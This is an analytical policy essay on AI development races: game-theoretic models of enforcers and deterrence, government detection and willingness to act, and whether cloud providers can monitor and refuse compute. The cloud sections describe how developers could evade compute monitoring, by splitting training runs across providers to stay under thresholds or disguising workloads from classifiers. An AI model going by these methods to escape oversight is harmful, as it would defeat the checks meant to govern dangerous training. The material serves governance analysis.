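The models by Armstrong and colleagues, Emery-Xu and colleagues, and Root include only the competitors. Tan adds a regulator, which makes unsafe deployment expensive but doesn't block it. A developer would have to deposit money before deploying, and would lose it if it deployed without independent safety certification. A disaster costs each of the two states D, so Tan calculates that the deposit should be 2D. He accepts that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, though a smaller deposit would still help.

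A deposit of 2D is probably too high for the scheme he describes. In his formula, the developer loses the deposit only if the AGI proves unsafe, but in his description, an uncertified developer loses it either way. If the loss is certain, a deposit of 2(1 − π)D has the same effect. In the example, where D is 100, that is 40 instead of 200.

An outside party could also raise the payoff from waiting. Tan suggests a treaty that guarantees the follower a share of the prize. If that share is k, a state wants to go first only when V exceeds I/[π(1 − 2k)], so an equal split removes the incentive to go first. In the example, a follower's share of 40% with D at 100, or 49% with D at 1,000, would make states wait as long as is best for them jointly. But the winner would have to hand over the share after gaining enormous power, and the follower would need a reason to expect it to do so.

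Blocking the rival raises the payoff from waiting in a different way. Tan doesn't consider this, but it is easy to add. Suppose that a third party blocks the rival's deployment with probability q, and that a blocked deployment brings neither gain nor disaster. A state that waits then expects −(1 − q)(1 − π)D, and it deploys only when V exceeds

[I + q(1 − π)D]/π.

The harm from a disaster now affects the decision again, multiplied by q, so it discourages a state from deploying to the extent that waiting might prevent the disaster. If q is zero, the result is the same as Tan's. If q is 1, the state deploys only when it expects to gain by doing so.

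An impartial enforcer might block the state itself as well. Suppose it blocks each attempt independently with probability q, that a blocked state still pays I, and that its rival may then try. The threshold becomes

I/[(1 − q)π] + q(1 − π)D/π.

The first term reflects deterrence, since the state may pay for a deployment that never happens. The second reflects assurance, since the world may avoid disaster if the state waits.

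Developers might instead doubt the government's will to act, and that doubt applies to all of them at once. Suppose the government blocks all deployments with probability q and otherwise blocks none. The threshold is then I/[(1 − q)π], which again doesn't depend on how harmful a disaster would be, because there is no disaster if the government acts, whatever the state decided, and the rival would have deployed anyway if it doesn't.

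| Chance of blocking (q) | D | Enforcer blocks only the rival | Enforcer may block either, independently | Enforcer blocks both or neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 or 1,000 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 18.8 | 22.9 | 16.7 |
| 0.25 | 1,000 | 75 | 79.2 | 16.7 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 25 | 37.5 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 137.5 | 150 | 25 |

The table shows how valuable the AGI has to be before a state deploys it. When the possible disaster is very large, a 25% chance of intervention raises that threshold more than sixfold if the doubt is about whether the enforcer will catch a particular project, but by only a third if the doubt is about whether the enforcer will act at all. A government that wants to reassure developers who fear catastrophe should therefore start by removing doubt about whether it will act, even if its monitoring is imperfect.

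This advice applies only to developers whose main fear is a shared disaster. In the first section's payoff example, the danger falls only on the developer that races, and the comparison is reversed. The assurance threshold drops from 0.22 to about 0.15 if the enforcer stops everybody or nobody, because a racer can no longer hope that the enforcer will stop only its rival.

Adding an enforcer also changes the behaviour of a state that considers itself the safer of the two. With disaster risks of 20% and 30%, a larger D makes it keener to deploy when q is below one third, and keener to wait when q is above one third. The turning point is

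q = 1 − (own risk/rival's risk).

The threshold for q is the same whether the enforcer blocks only the rival or may block either state independently. A state that thinks its rival is twice as likely as itself to cause a disaster needs q to exceed 0.5, and if it thinks the rival is ten times as likely, q must exceed 0.9. Assurance can therefore make fear of disaster a reason to wait rather than race, but the developers who consider their rivals most dangerous will need the most assurance.

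Intervention could also reduce the pressure to cut corners that Emery-Xu and colleagues find between closely matched states. In their model, if two states know that they are equally capable, each chooses a safety level of 2/(me), or complete safety if that is more than 1. With m at 5 and enmity (e) at 0.9, the level is 0.44. Suppose a third party has a 25% chance of disabling the winning project, however careful it has been, so that the loser deploys instead. Cutting corners then does only half as much to raise a state's chance of deploying, and both states raise their safety to 0.89. This works even if the third party cannot tell a safe project from a reckless one, because the threat makes being ahead less decisive. The threat has to apply to both states, though, because if only one risked losing a careful project, as in the earlier example of Chinese sabotage, that state would have less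 reason to be careful.

In all these extensions, the enforcer's behaviour is a fixed number that both sides know. A real government would respond to what developers did, and developers would then hide their work or speed up, as the critics of deterrence expect. No one has measured enmity or decisiveness in the AI race, and Emery-Xu and colleagues say that decisiveness is difficult to quantify. The formulas can show the direction of a change's effect and what that effect depends on, but not how credible an actual government's threat would have to be.

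Models without an enforcer can still help show what an enforcer would have to change. Tan finds that the prospect of disaster doesn't deter racing, but in that model nobody expects the rival to be stopped, so the finding isn't evidence that a government's threat would fail. Nor does the finding that ignorance is safest support strategic ambiguity. It applies to teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, and so can't tell whether gambling would help them. A developer that is unsure whether a government will intervene may still know that it is behind, and may decide that it will probably get away with racing.

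## Whether a government would notice, act and succeed

The race models take the probability of intervention, q, as given. In practice, a government has to notice that a project has crossed the trigger (detection), decide to act (will) and then stop the project (effect). So q is the product of the probabilities of these three steps, each given that the earlier steps have happened.

Suppose that detection is 0.6, will is 0.5 and effect is 0.7. None of these looks hopeless, but

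q = 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21,

which is just below both thresholds in the payoff example (about 0.22 and 0.25), so both developers race. If will rises to 0.6, q becomes 0.252 and both are cautious. Adding 0.1 to detection instead would give 0.245, and adding it to effect would give 0.24, neither of which is quite enough to make both cautious. An improvement in the weakest of the three does the most good, and q can never exceed the weakest. If developers think a government has only a 20% chance of acting on what it finds, it can't reach 0.25 by buying better satellites.

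These results assume that the third party stops each project independently. Suppose instead that the government is either willing to stop both projects or willing to stop neither, while detection and whether intervention works still vary by project. When q is 0.21, a developer whose rival races would then get 35.6 from racing and 36.8 from caution, so one developer would hold back while the other still raced.

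### What a government could see

States usually judge each other's AI progress by computing power, chips and data centres. AI Frontiers argues that these signs lead to both false alarms and missed advances. If China stockpiled advanced chips for a national cloud computing programme, American analysts might wrongly conclude that it was rushing towards superintelligence. They might also miss a new algorithm, model architecture or way of using data that brought large gains without any visible construction.

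The main example of a rival's model surprising a government is DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025 after spending much less than American developers spent on leading models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. This is good evidence that governments can misjudge how capable a rival's models are, but weaker evidence that they would miss a large training run. DeepSeek-R1's training used about four times as much computing as the MIRI researchers' proposed agreement would allow, so the agreement would have prohibited it, but enforcing the limit would have required inspectors to be able to find training runs of that size.

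Monitoring rivals is also harder for some governments than for others. AI Frontiers counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing advanced models, which is a lot for a foreign intelligence service to follow, but their security is poor. Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate, although many Chinese companies publish their models. An American developer that wants assurance about a Chinese rival therefore depends on surveillance that is harder to carry out. A government could make surveillance harder still by spreading false information that understates its progress. A spy who can measure a rival's progress may also be able to steal its work, so the rival has reason to treat monitoring as part of the race.

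Delaney is more optimistic about timing. He thinks China would probably notice the trend and have time to respond if the move to superintelligence takes months to years. A faster change could take China by surprise, while a slower one might never give the United States a decisive advantage. He accepts that an algorithmic breakthrough could cause a sudden jump, but says this would be surprising after years of fairly steady progress.

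MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) raises the more basic problem of choosing what should trigger a response. Under its checklist for successful deterrence, a developer must be unable to do the dangerous thing without setting off the trigger, outsiders must be able to monitor it, and the threatening state must be able to explain it clearly. Fully automated AI research, the trigger that Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest, is hard for outsiders to monitor. AI speeds up researchers' work gradually, so a developer can approach the trigger in small steps, none of which seems to justify a response. A model trained to write software will probably also be better at AI research, whether or not its developer wanted that. Developers can't reliably predict how capable a new model will be, and they can make it considerably more capable after training.

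A foreign government may be trying to discover something the developer itself doesn't know. METR, for instance, thought Anthropic might have been slow to notice its own models crossing an early-warning threshold for automated research, despite having full access to them.

Supporters of MAIM hope that threats of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to respond to something it can't see without inspections. It could threaten more visible targets until the rival accepted inspections, but that would be a much more aggressive policy, and states have good reason to resist blackmail. MIRI would rather move the trigger earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Outsiders could monitor those much more easily, but an earlier trigger would delay some of the benefits of advanced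 AI and affect many projects that were never going to be dangerous.

### False alarms

Suppose that 5% of large AI projects are dangerous, and that a government's monitoring flags 80% of the dangerous projects and 10% of the harmless ones. Out of every 1,000 projects, it would flag 40 of the 50 dangerous ones and 95 of the 950 harmless ones. If the government stopped all 135 flagged projects, about 70% of them would be harmless.

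If the threat works and developers become more careful, a smaller share of flagged projects will be dangerous. If only 1% of all projects are dangerous, for example, about 7% of flagged projects will be dangerous. The government would then have less reason to trust each alarm, even though its monitoring was as good as before.

The 30% figure matters to a government deciding whether to act, but the 80% and 10% figures matter more to a developer because they determine how much racing adds to its risk of being stopped. Suppose the government acts on half of its alarms and its action works 70% of the time. A racing project then has a 28% chance of being stopped, compared with 3.5% for a careful one. Against a cautious rival, racing is worth about 48.1 in the payoff example and caution about 49.9, so the developer chooses caution.

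Now suppose the monitoring is cruder and flags 40% of harmless projects. A racer still faces a 28% chance of being stopped, but a careful developer now faces a 14% chance. Caution is worth about 49.0 and racing about 49.6, because the government might also stop the careful rival by mistake. The developer therefore races even though the threat to racers is unchanged, because deterrence depends on the difference between a racer's chance of being stopped and a careful developer's.

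A company has less to gain from training carefully if it expects the government to punish it anyway for reasons unrelated to danger. TechRadar's *'Whoever wins AI, wins!' Trump warns 'traitors and leakers' to 'beware'* reports that the White House tried and failed to label Anthropic a national security supply chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for military purposes and mass surveillance.

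Stricter standards of evidence would reduce false alarms. In *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, Wasinger and Yang (2026) propose that the American government should be able to shut down dangerous computing, but only if the evidence meets an extraordinary standard. Suppose this standard lowers the share of dangerous projects flagged from 80% to 40%, and the share of harmless ones from 10% to 1%. About 68% of flagged projects are then dangerous, but with will at 0.5 and effect at 0.7, q is only 0.14. Better evidence may well make a government more willing to act, but will would have to rise to 0.9 to make up for the dangerous projects no longer flagged and bring q back to 0.252.

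### Why a government might not carry out its threat

A threat that works places little burden on the government, which never has to carry it out. Once a developer has crossed the threshold for action, the threat has failed, and the government has to decide whether acting is worthwhile now. The drawbacks of intervening would come quickly, but the benefits would depend on the alarm being correct and the intervention succeeding.

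If 30% of flagged projects are dangerous and intervention works 70% of the time, acting on an alarm prevents a disaster in 21% of cases. Intervention is then worthwhile only if the disaster would be nearly five times as bad as the harm from intervening. With the stricter evidence, the disaster need only be about twice as bad. Human extinction would easily meet either threshold. But many leaders don't believe the stakes are so high, and attacking a nuclear power could itself be catastrophic. A developer that expects the government to hesitate will take the threat less seriously from the start.

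A government's reasons for hesitating depend on where the project is. If it halts a leading company at home, it may hand the lead to a foreign rival. MIRI suggests that governments may let companies pursue superintelligence because they fear spoiling their own country's chance of winning. A government that acts against a project abroad risks retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney add that most people see training AI as normal and legitimate, and firing missiles at data centres as unacceptable. To overcome that view, leaders would have to be highly confident that superintelligence would give a rival decisive power, rather than just accept that it could in theory.

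RAND has tried to study such decisions through exercises that simulate a meeting of the American president's senior national security officials. Participants recommend how the government should respond to an acute crisis involving advanced AI. The exercises can reveal which options officials would find hard to choose, though people may be braver in an exercise than in a real crisis.

A government can make its threats more believable by putting its response into law, which limits its freedom to back down. Wasinger and Yang want Congress to define the triggers and powers in advance, because a real threat might unfold in hours. An independent body would quickly authorise a shutdown, courts and Congress would then have to review it, and the order would expire automatically. This would avoid the problem Congressman Lieu saw in June, when the Commerce Department had to rely on an export law. But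 their plan allows the government to act without requiring it to, and a president might hesitate for reasons other than legal obstacles. A law that required a regulator to act once a project crossed the trigger would make it harder to back down.

Delegating the decision to a regulator responsible only for safety could also help, because such a regulator loses less than a president does by halting a popular company in the middle of a race with China. Governments give central banks independence for a similar reason, since politicians facing an election are tempted to keep interest rates low. The arrangement works only if the president can't easily overrule the regulator or dismiss its head.

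Automatic sanctions take effect unless someone decides to stop them. For example, a developer's licence to buy advanced chips could lapse every three months unless inspectors confirmed that the developer had stayed below the trigger. A government that wanted to spare the developer would have to do so openly.

Reputation is less dependable. A government that has carried out earlier threats would damage its reputation by backing down, and MIRI thinks an escalation ladder might let a state show its determination in small steps. But a reputation is valuable because it helps in later disputes. If leaders believe superintelligence will settle the competition for good, they have less reason to protect their reputation when the threat matters most.

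All of these methods also commit the government to acting on false alarms. That is tolerable if the automatic response is a temporary halt in chip deliveries, which the government can reverse, apologize for and compensate, but it would be reckless if the response were a missile strike. Governments can therefore bind themselves most safely to the mildest responses, and threats of the severe ones, which MAIM relies on as a last resort, will remain harder to believe.

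### How long an interrupted project would be delayed

An intervention may damage a project without stopping it. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a developer can rebuild data centres or move its training elsewhere, and that a determined government could put important facilities underground. They don't estimate how long any of this would take.

MIRI also expects sabotage to delay projects but not prevent them, since developers can return to an earlier copy of a model. In two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly. Both sides continued at a slower pace, and MIRI had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development. MIRI acknowledges that the sample is limited. The players also relied on assumptions about how well sabotage would work, so the exercises are better evidence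 of what people familiar with the subject expect than of what would happen.

In the payoff example, a stopped project can't be first. Suppose instead that a disrupted racer still has a 30% chance of coming first. Racing against a cautious rival is then worth 70 − 50q, where q is the chance of disruption, and the deterrence threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.4. If the disrupted racer still has a 50% chance, the threshold is about 0.67. If it has a 60% chance, even certain disruption would only make racing and caution equally attractive.

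The effect of a delay depends on its length relative to the lead. A three-month delay would be a serious setback for one of the top American companies, among which Amodei considers a six-week lead very substantial. The United States would probably keep its lead over China after such a delay if ChinaTalk's estimate of six to seven months is right. If both countries disrupted each other equally, as in the exercises, their order would stay the same, and neither would have a new reason to be careful. The slower race might still allow more time for safety research.

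A reckless rival gains time on a cautious developer unless it is delayed by at least as much time as the developer's safety work adds. If careful training takes six months longer and sabotage delays the rival by three, the rival still gains three months by being reckless.

In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM argued that the gap between states is what matters, so stealing a rival's model could count as sabotage. Theft could weaken the incentive to race, because being first would be worth less if others soon had the same system. But it wouldn't reassure anyone who feared that the model itself was dangerous, since two states would then have it.

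A government's chances of noticing a dangerous project, acting against it and succeeding are likely to differ a great deal between domestic and foreign projects. Suppose a government has an 80% chance of noticing a domestic project and, if it acts, a 95% chance of stopping it by legal order. Then q reaches 0.25 if the government has a 33% chance of acting. If the chances of noticing and stopping a foreign project are each 50%, q reaches 0.25 only if the government is certain to act. The main obstacle at home is therefore political, whereas even a fully determined government might not be able to make its threat against a foreign project strong enough.

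### What governments had said and done by December 2026

President Trump has been fairly clear that he doesn't want to slow AI down. In September 2026 he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to TechRadar. But in the same post he claimed "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies and said his administration had stopped Anthropic and others from doing bad things. TechRadar objects that there is no federal AI regulation. A developer could reasonably conclude that the president won't restrain the industry as a whole but might act against a particular company at any time.

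Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told CNBC on 30 September that he rejected a pause on more advanced models, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He also argued that consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with harm from AI. Such laws mostly apply after harm has occurred, so they offer little assurance to a developer worried about a rival's next training run. The White House accord of the same month relies on companies' own controls and on outside reviews, all of which are voluntary.

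On 4 October Trump put Clayton in charge of a new government task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its report is due within 120 days, or by early February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing The Wall Street Journal, says the task force will treat industry as the main manager of AI risks and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities. Clayton also said that "the risk of not being first is high". The report may improve detection, because the task force is reviewing how companies report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The task force seems less likely to recommend a new power to halt training.

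The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), by the law firm Bracewell, describes the task force's purpose as coordinating enforcement against the misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. It will also advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". This is a real commitment to enforce the law against people who misuse AI, but a company that raced to build a dangerous system without breaking any existing law would have little to fear from it.

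The United States and China have started to talk about AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that a joint dialogue would meet by November. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the talks are meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and create a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Shared testing methods might help each government recognise a dangerous model, but an incident channel is useful mainly after something has gone wrong.

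Neither country has promised through these talks to stop any kind of training. Trump said on 29 September that he didn't want to work with Xi Jinping on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. When they met in China in November, the two leaders agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included the agreement. Trump also said the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence.

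The European Union has gone further in law. Since August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission restrict a general-purpose AI model's access to the European market. The Commission doesn't have to use this power, so developers still have to guess how willing it would be to do so. The sanction also targets sales. It could be costly for a company that needs European customers, but a developer could still train a model elsewhere and use it internally to speed up its own research, the danger that most worries supporters of MAIM.

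Some of the most explicit discussion of force has come from outside government. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, former White House official Jacob Stokes recommends a simulated crisis in which officials would work out when and how they might halt Chinese work on AGI. He also recommends better ways to track the resources needed to build AGI, and warns that its arrival may be neither a distinct event nor an observable one. The options he discusses include sabotage and, as the most dangerous last resort, missile and bomb attacks, according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. According to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, Stokes wants Washington to start working out what intelligence would justify such measures.

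Stokes proposes preparation, and his report doesn't commit the government to anything. The United States would also be intervening as China's competitor in the race, not as a third party. Still, the report has attracted attention in China, where *Military strikes on China’s data centers?*, a commentary in the state-run Global Times, called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It also suggested that some of the ideas could enter official policy, since people move between CNAS and the government. Chinese developers might therefore come to expect intervention, although the US government has never threatened it, and respond by being cautious or by protecting and hiding their work.

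TechRadar mentions that Iranian missiles hit Amazon Web Services data centres and knocked some American military capabilities offline, which suggests that missiles can interrupt AI services. But it doesn't say how long the interruption lasted or describe the strikes as an attempt to stop anybody from training a model. The strikes are therefore poor evidence about whether a threat would restrain racing.

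In the table, a refusal means that a government has rejected slowing or stopping dangerous training. Ambiguity includes uncertainty that nobody created on purpose.

| Statement or action | Stance towards dangerous training | Part of q it could change | Developer known to have changed course because of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's and Clayton's remarks | Refusal for the industry, ambiguity for individual companies | Will | None |
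| White House accord | Refusal, since companies oversee themselves | Detection, slightly | None known to have slowed down |
| American action against Anthropic, June 2026 | Ambiguity, since no commitment came first | Will and effect | Anthropic, which suspended two models |
| Super Intelligence Force | Ambiguity until it reports | Detection, perhaps will | None |
| Justice Department task force | No stance on training, but a commitment to act against misuse | Little | None |
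| US–China dialogue | Ambiguity | Detection | None |
| European Commission's market power | Ambiguity, since the Commission may act but need not | Will and effect | None |
| Stokes's report | Ambiguity, from a private proposal | Beliefs about will | None |
| Iran's strikes | No stance on training | Beliefs about effect | None |

Anthropic's suspension of its two models shows that the American government can make a domestic company withdraw a product quickly. But the dispute was about access to finished models, so it doesn't show that the government would halt a training run. Nor does it show that the possibility of a halt had made Anthropic more careful beforehand, since the company was responding to action the government had already taken. The training delay that Amodei announced in November was the company's own decision.

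None of these governments had made a clear commitment to stop dangerous training, so the other rows don't show that developers ignore threats. A company that privately changed its plans because it feared intervention would also have little reason to announce it.

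## Whether cloud providers can and would refuse computing power

A cloud provider can halt a training run by refusing to serve the customer, whereas a government needs legal authority at home and may need sabotage or force abroad. The provider knows who is paying and can cut off access to its chips remotely, so if it decided to act, it would almost certainly succeed in stopping work on them. It is less clear whether the provider would notice that a customer's training was dangerous, whether it would want to act, and whether the customer could continue elsewhere.

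### What a provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles for providers. As securers, they would protect models from theft. As record keepers, they would record who uses how much computing power. As verifiers, they would confirm customers' identities and check that their work matched what they had declared. As enforcers, they would limit or cut off customers who broke the rules. Providers already close accounts, which is technically easy, but they cannot yet block one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data.

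The table summarises what Heim and colleagues found providers could observe.

| Information | Does the provider usually have it? | What it can reveal | Could the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details and internet addresses | Yes | Who the customer is | Yes, much of it |
| Type and number of chips, and hours of use | Yes | The most computing a run could have used | Hardly at all |
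| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes | Whether the work looks like training | Yes, but the work would probably become less efficient |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | The same, more precisely | Yes, with a similar loss |
| Code, training data and model settings | No | What the customer is building | The provider can't normally inspect it |

A large training run stands out because tens of thousands of chips work at a steady rate for weeks, exchange data in regular patterns and communicate little with the outside world. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, software distinguished AI workloads across ten model architectures with 95% accuracy. But the researchers had generated most of the examples themselves, and these were probably more uniform than real customers' work. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent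 company to a regulator. Unlike a foreign intelligence service, though, a provider can ask the customer for an explanation first.

Training runs are harder to identify when the customer is trying to hide them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that nobody had systematically tested these classifiers against deliberate evasion, and that they become less accurate when a customer spreads training over several providers. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), published two months later, claims that its own classifier is the state of the art in robust monitoring, so the gap may be narrowing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests taking measurements directly from the chips or network switches, which would give regulators more confidence that a report was genuine. Customers might also be able to prove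 certain facts about a run without revealing their code.

A provider could not use any of these methods to tell whether a run was dangerous. It could enforce a limit on computing power, or refuse large runs by anyone without a licence, because it can check how much computing power a customer uses and whether they have a licence. It would struggle to enforce a trigger such as an intelligence recursion, which depends on what AI systems are doing for their developer. Much automated research would consist of running finished models, and *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) leaves open whether even misuse that involves running models on a large scale would look unusual to a provider.

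### How many chips a large run needs

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations. Suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is roughly 40% of the top speed of Nvidia's H100. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, one chip performs 3.1 × 10²¹ operations. The number of chips needed is therefore

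10²⁶ / (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,000.

Heim and colleagues put the number at around 60,000 H100s for the same 90 days, assuming that the chips achieve 34% of their top speed. This implies a top speed of about 6.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip. With a top speed of about 10¹⁵, the number would be about 38,000. If Heim and colleagues are right, a large run is easier to notice than the lower figure suggests. Newer chips make a run harder to notice, because doubling a chip's speed halves the number required.

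A provider would almost certainly notice one customer using 32,000 chips, because it would have to reserve them for three months and bill for 69 million chip-hours. But the customer could make the work harder to notice by dividing it.

| Arrangement | Chips at each provider | Operations at each provider |
|---|---|---|
| One provider for 90 days | 32,000 | 10²⁶ |
| Three providers at once for 90 days | 10,700 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
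| Three providers in turn, for 30 days each | 32,000 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Ten providers at once for 90 days | 3,200 | 10²⁵ |

Providers that checked only whether their own totals had reached 10²⁶ would miss the last three cases. If they also measured the speed of the work, they would notice a customer that used three providers in turn, because each would be supplying all 32,000 chips for a month. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to estimate both the total and the speed. If the customer used three providers at once, each would see an unusually large customer, but none could tell that the run had crossed the threshold without comparing records. Heim and colleagues think providers could share such information without exposing customers' secrets, though it might raise problems under competition law.

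They also argue that splitting a training run among providers becomes impractical if the threshold is slightly above what current models need. A new generation of models has usually needed about ten times as much computing power as the last. A developer planning a run of 10²⁷ operations would therefore need more than ten providers to keep each below 10²⁶, and each would have to supply up to 32,000 chips, which few providers can do.

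This argument is strongest when the threshold is new. If algorithms improve as fast as MIRI's researchers estimate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two, which takes only about 3,600 chips for 90 days. The developer could then train at a single provider without reaching the threshold. Heim and colleagues accept that regulators would have to keep revising the number. They wrote when large-scale training needed chips in one place, but *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) reports that recent advances have made training across scattered hardware more feasible.

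### What providers have promised and done

No large cloud provider appears to have publicly promised to refuse computing power to customers whose AI training is dangerous. Heim and colleagues suggested in 2024 that providers could add rules on AI development to their terms of service and enforce them without waiting for a law, which implies such rules were not yet standard. A developer would have to guess whether its provider would intervene, based on how providers had treated other customers.

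In January 2021, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with supporters of President Trump, after complaining for weeks about posts that encouraged violence. It gave Parler about a day's notice on 9 January, three days after the attack on the US Capitol. Parler went offline and sued, but a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. Parler found another host and came back online after about five weeks.

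Microsoft took longer to act against an Israeli military intelligence unit in 2025. Journalists reported in early August that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and after a review it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services in late September. The company said it had examined its own business records without reading the customer's data. According to press reports, the unit had already moved the data off Microsoft's cloud and planned to use Amazon instead.

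Both companies acted under their own terms, without a court order, which shows that a provider can refuse a customer when it wants to. But in both cases outsiders had drawn attention to the harm and the company was under public pressure to act, whereas a dangerous training run might produce no visible harm until it was finished. Both customers also found alternatives, although moving a website or stored recordings is much easier than finding tens of thousands of unused chips. A developer that was cut off could save its partly trained model and continue later, but it might wait months for enough computing power.

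### What American law requires of providers

In early 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify foreign customers' identities and report their large training runs. The proposal was still a draft a year later, according to *Managing the Risks of China's Access to U.S. Data* (Harrell, 2025). President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in early 2025, and no final rule appears to have followed. The proposal would have done little to stop dangerous training. It didn't cover American developers. Heim and colleagues also point out that the government could have made providers block foreign customers with a record of malicious cyber activity, but had no explicit power to make them stop a training run because somebody might later misuse the model.

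The government has since gone much further against Chinese customers. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), covers overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau and several other countries. It took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). One of its stated aims is to make it harder for these companies to train advanced models on American chips.

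National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives one of these companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on a chip's speed and the precision of its calculations. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At the speed assumed above, 760 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, but could reach the 10²⁴ limit in MIRI's proposed agreement in under six weeks. Data centres that share a workload count as one, so a customer can't avoid the rule by dividing a run between them.

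The rule requires chip suppliers to check data centres, and data centres to check their customers. If a data centre cannot or will not say who its customers are, the supplier must resolve that warning sign before shipping. A data centre that later starts serving a Chinese company needs a licence even for chips it already has. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), businesses that already provide Chinese companies with this access have 90 days to obtain a licence. The licence requirement also applies when someone else uses rented chips to train a model for a Chinese company.

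The US government had already used chip sales in a similar way. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, some Chinese buyers could receive advanced chips only if they screened their own remote users. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* reports that Nvidia also set a condition, telling data-centre operators to get 51% of their business from non-Chinese companies. This condition is far weaker than the government's rule, because an operator with 100,000 H100s could still rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies, enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations in about two months.

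The November rule comes closer than anything else in American law to a commitment to refuse computing power. The conditions for refusal are announced in advance, providers can observe whether a customer meets them, and refusing requires no force. But refusal depends on who owns the customer and how much computing power it rents, not on how dangerously it behaves. Like earlier export controls, the rule slows Chinese developers without giving them a reason to be careful, and it doesn't restrict American ones.

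Developers also have reason to doubt that the rule will last. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) notes that the bureau concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing cloud computing was not an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the bureau had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The House had passed that bill by 369 votes to 22 in January, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports, but it had not become law when the bureau issued its rule. WilmerHale also sees signs of a split within the government, because the bureau's announcement said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and ordered the rule.

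The bureau now maintains that renting such computing power to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Many data centres apparently believed it was legal, in which case the prohibition could not have deterred them.

### Why a provider might keep serving the customer

A provider that refuses to rent out 32,000 chips for a 90-day training run gives up nearly $140 million, assuming a price of $2 per chip-hour. If the customer goes to a competitor, the provider loses that revenue and the world is no safer. Each provider may therefore be unwilling to refuse alone but prefer a rule that makes all of them refuse. The cautious developers who would slow down if their rivals did are in much the same position.

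Many providers also have a stake in the race. Microsoft has close financial ties to OpenAI, as Amazon does to Anthropic, and Google sells computing power to Anthropic while building its own models. Heim and colleagues warn that a provider and a developer with shared financial interests have unusually strong incentives to agree on false reports. A provider that has invested in its customer may also be too slow to refuse service, while one that competes with its customer may refuse too readily, since refusing would hold back a rival even if that rival was careful. Other developers would have trouble trusting either provider to enforce the rules impartially.

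Some developers own their data centres, so no outside cloud provider could refuse them computing power. Heim and colleagues include such companies in their scheme and suggest inspections, protection for whistleblowers and possibly licences for large operators. These measures could work, but the third party would be the government rather than a cloud provider. A rule that covered only rented chips would favour companies that owned their own. This would be one-sided enforcement, with the developers that rent as the exposed rivals.

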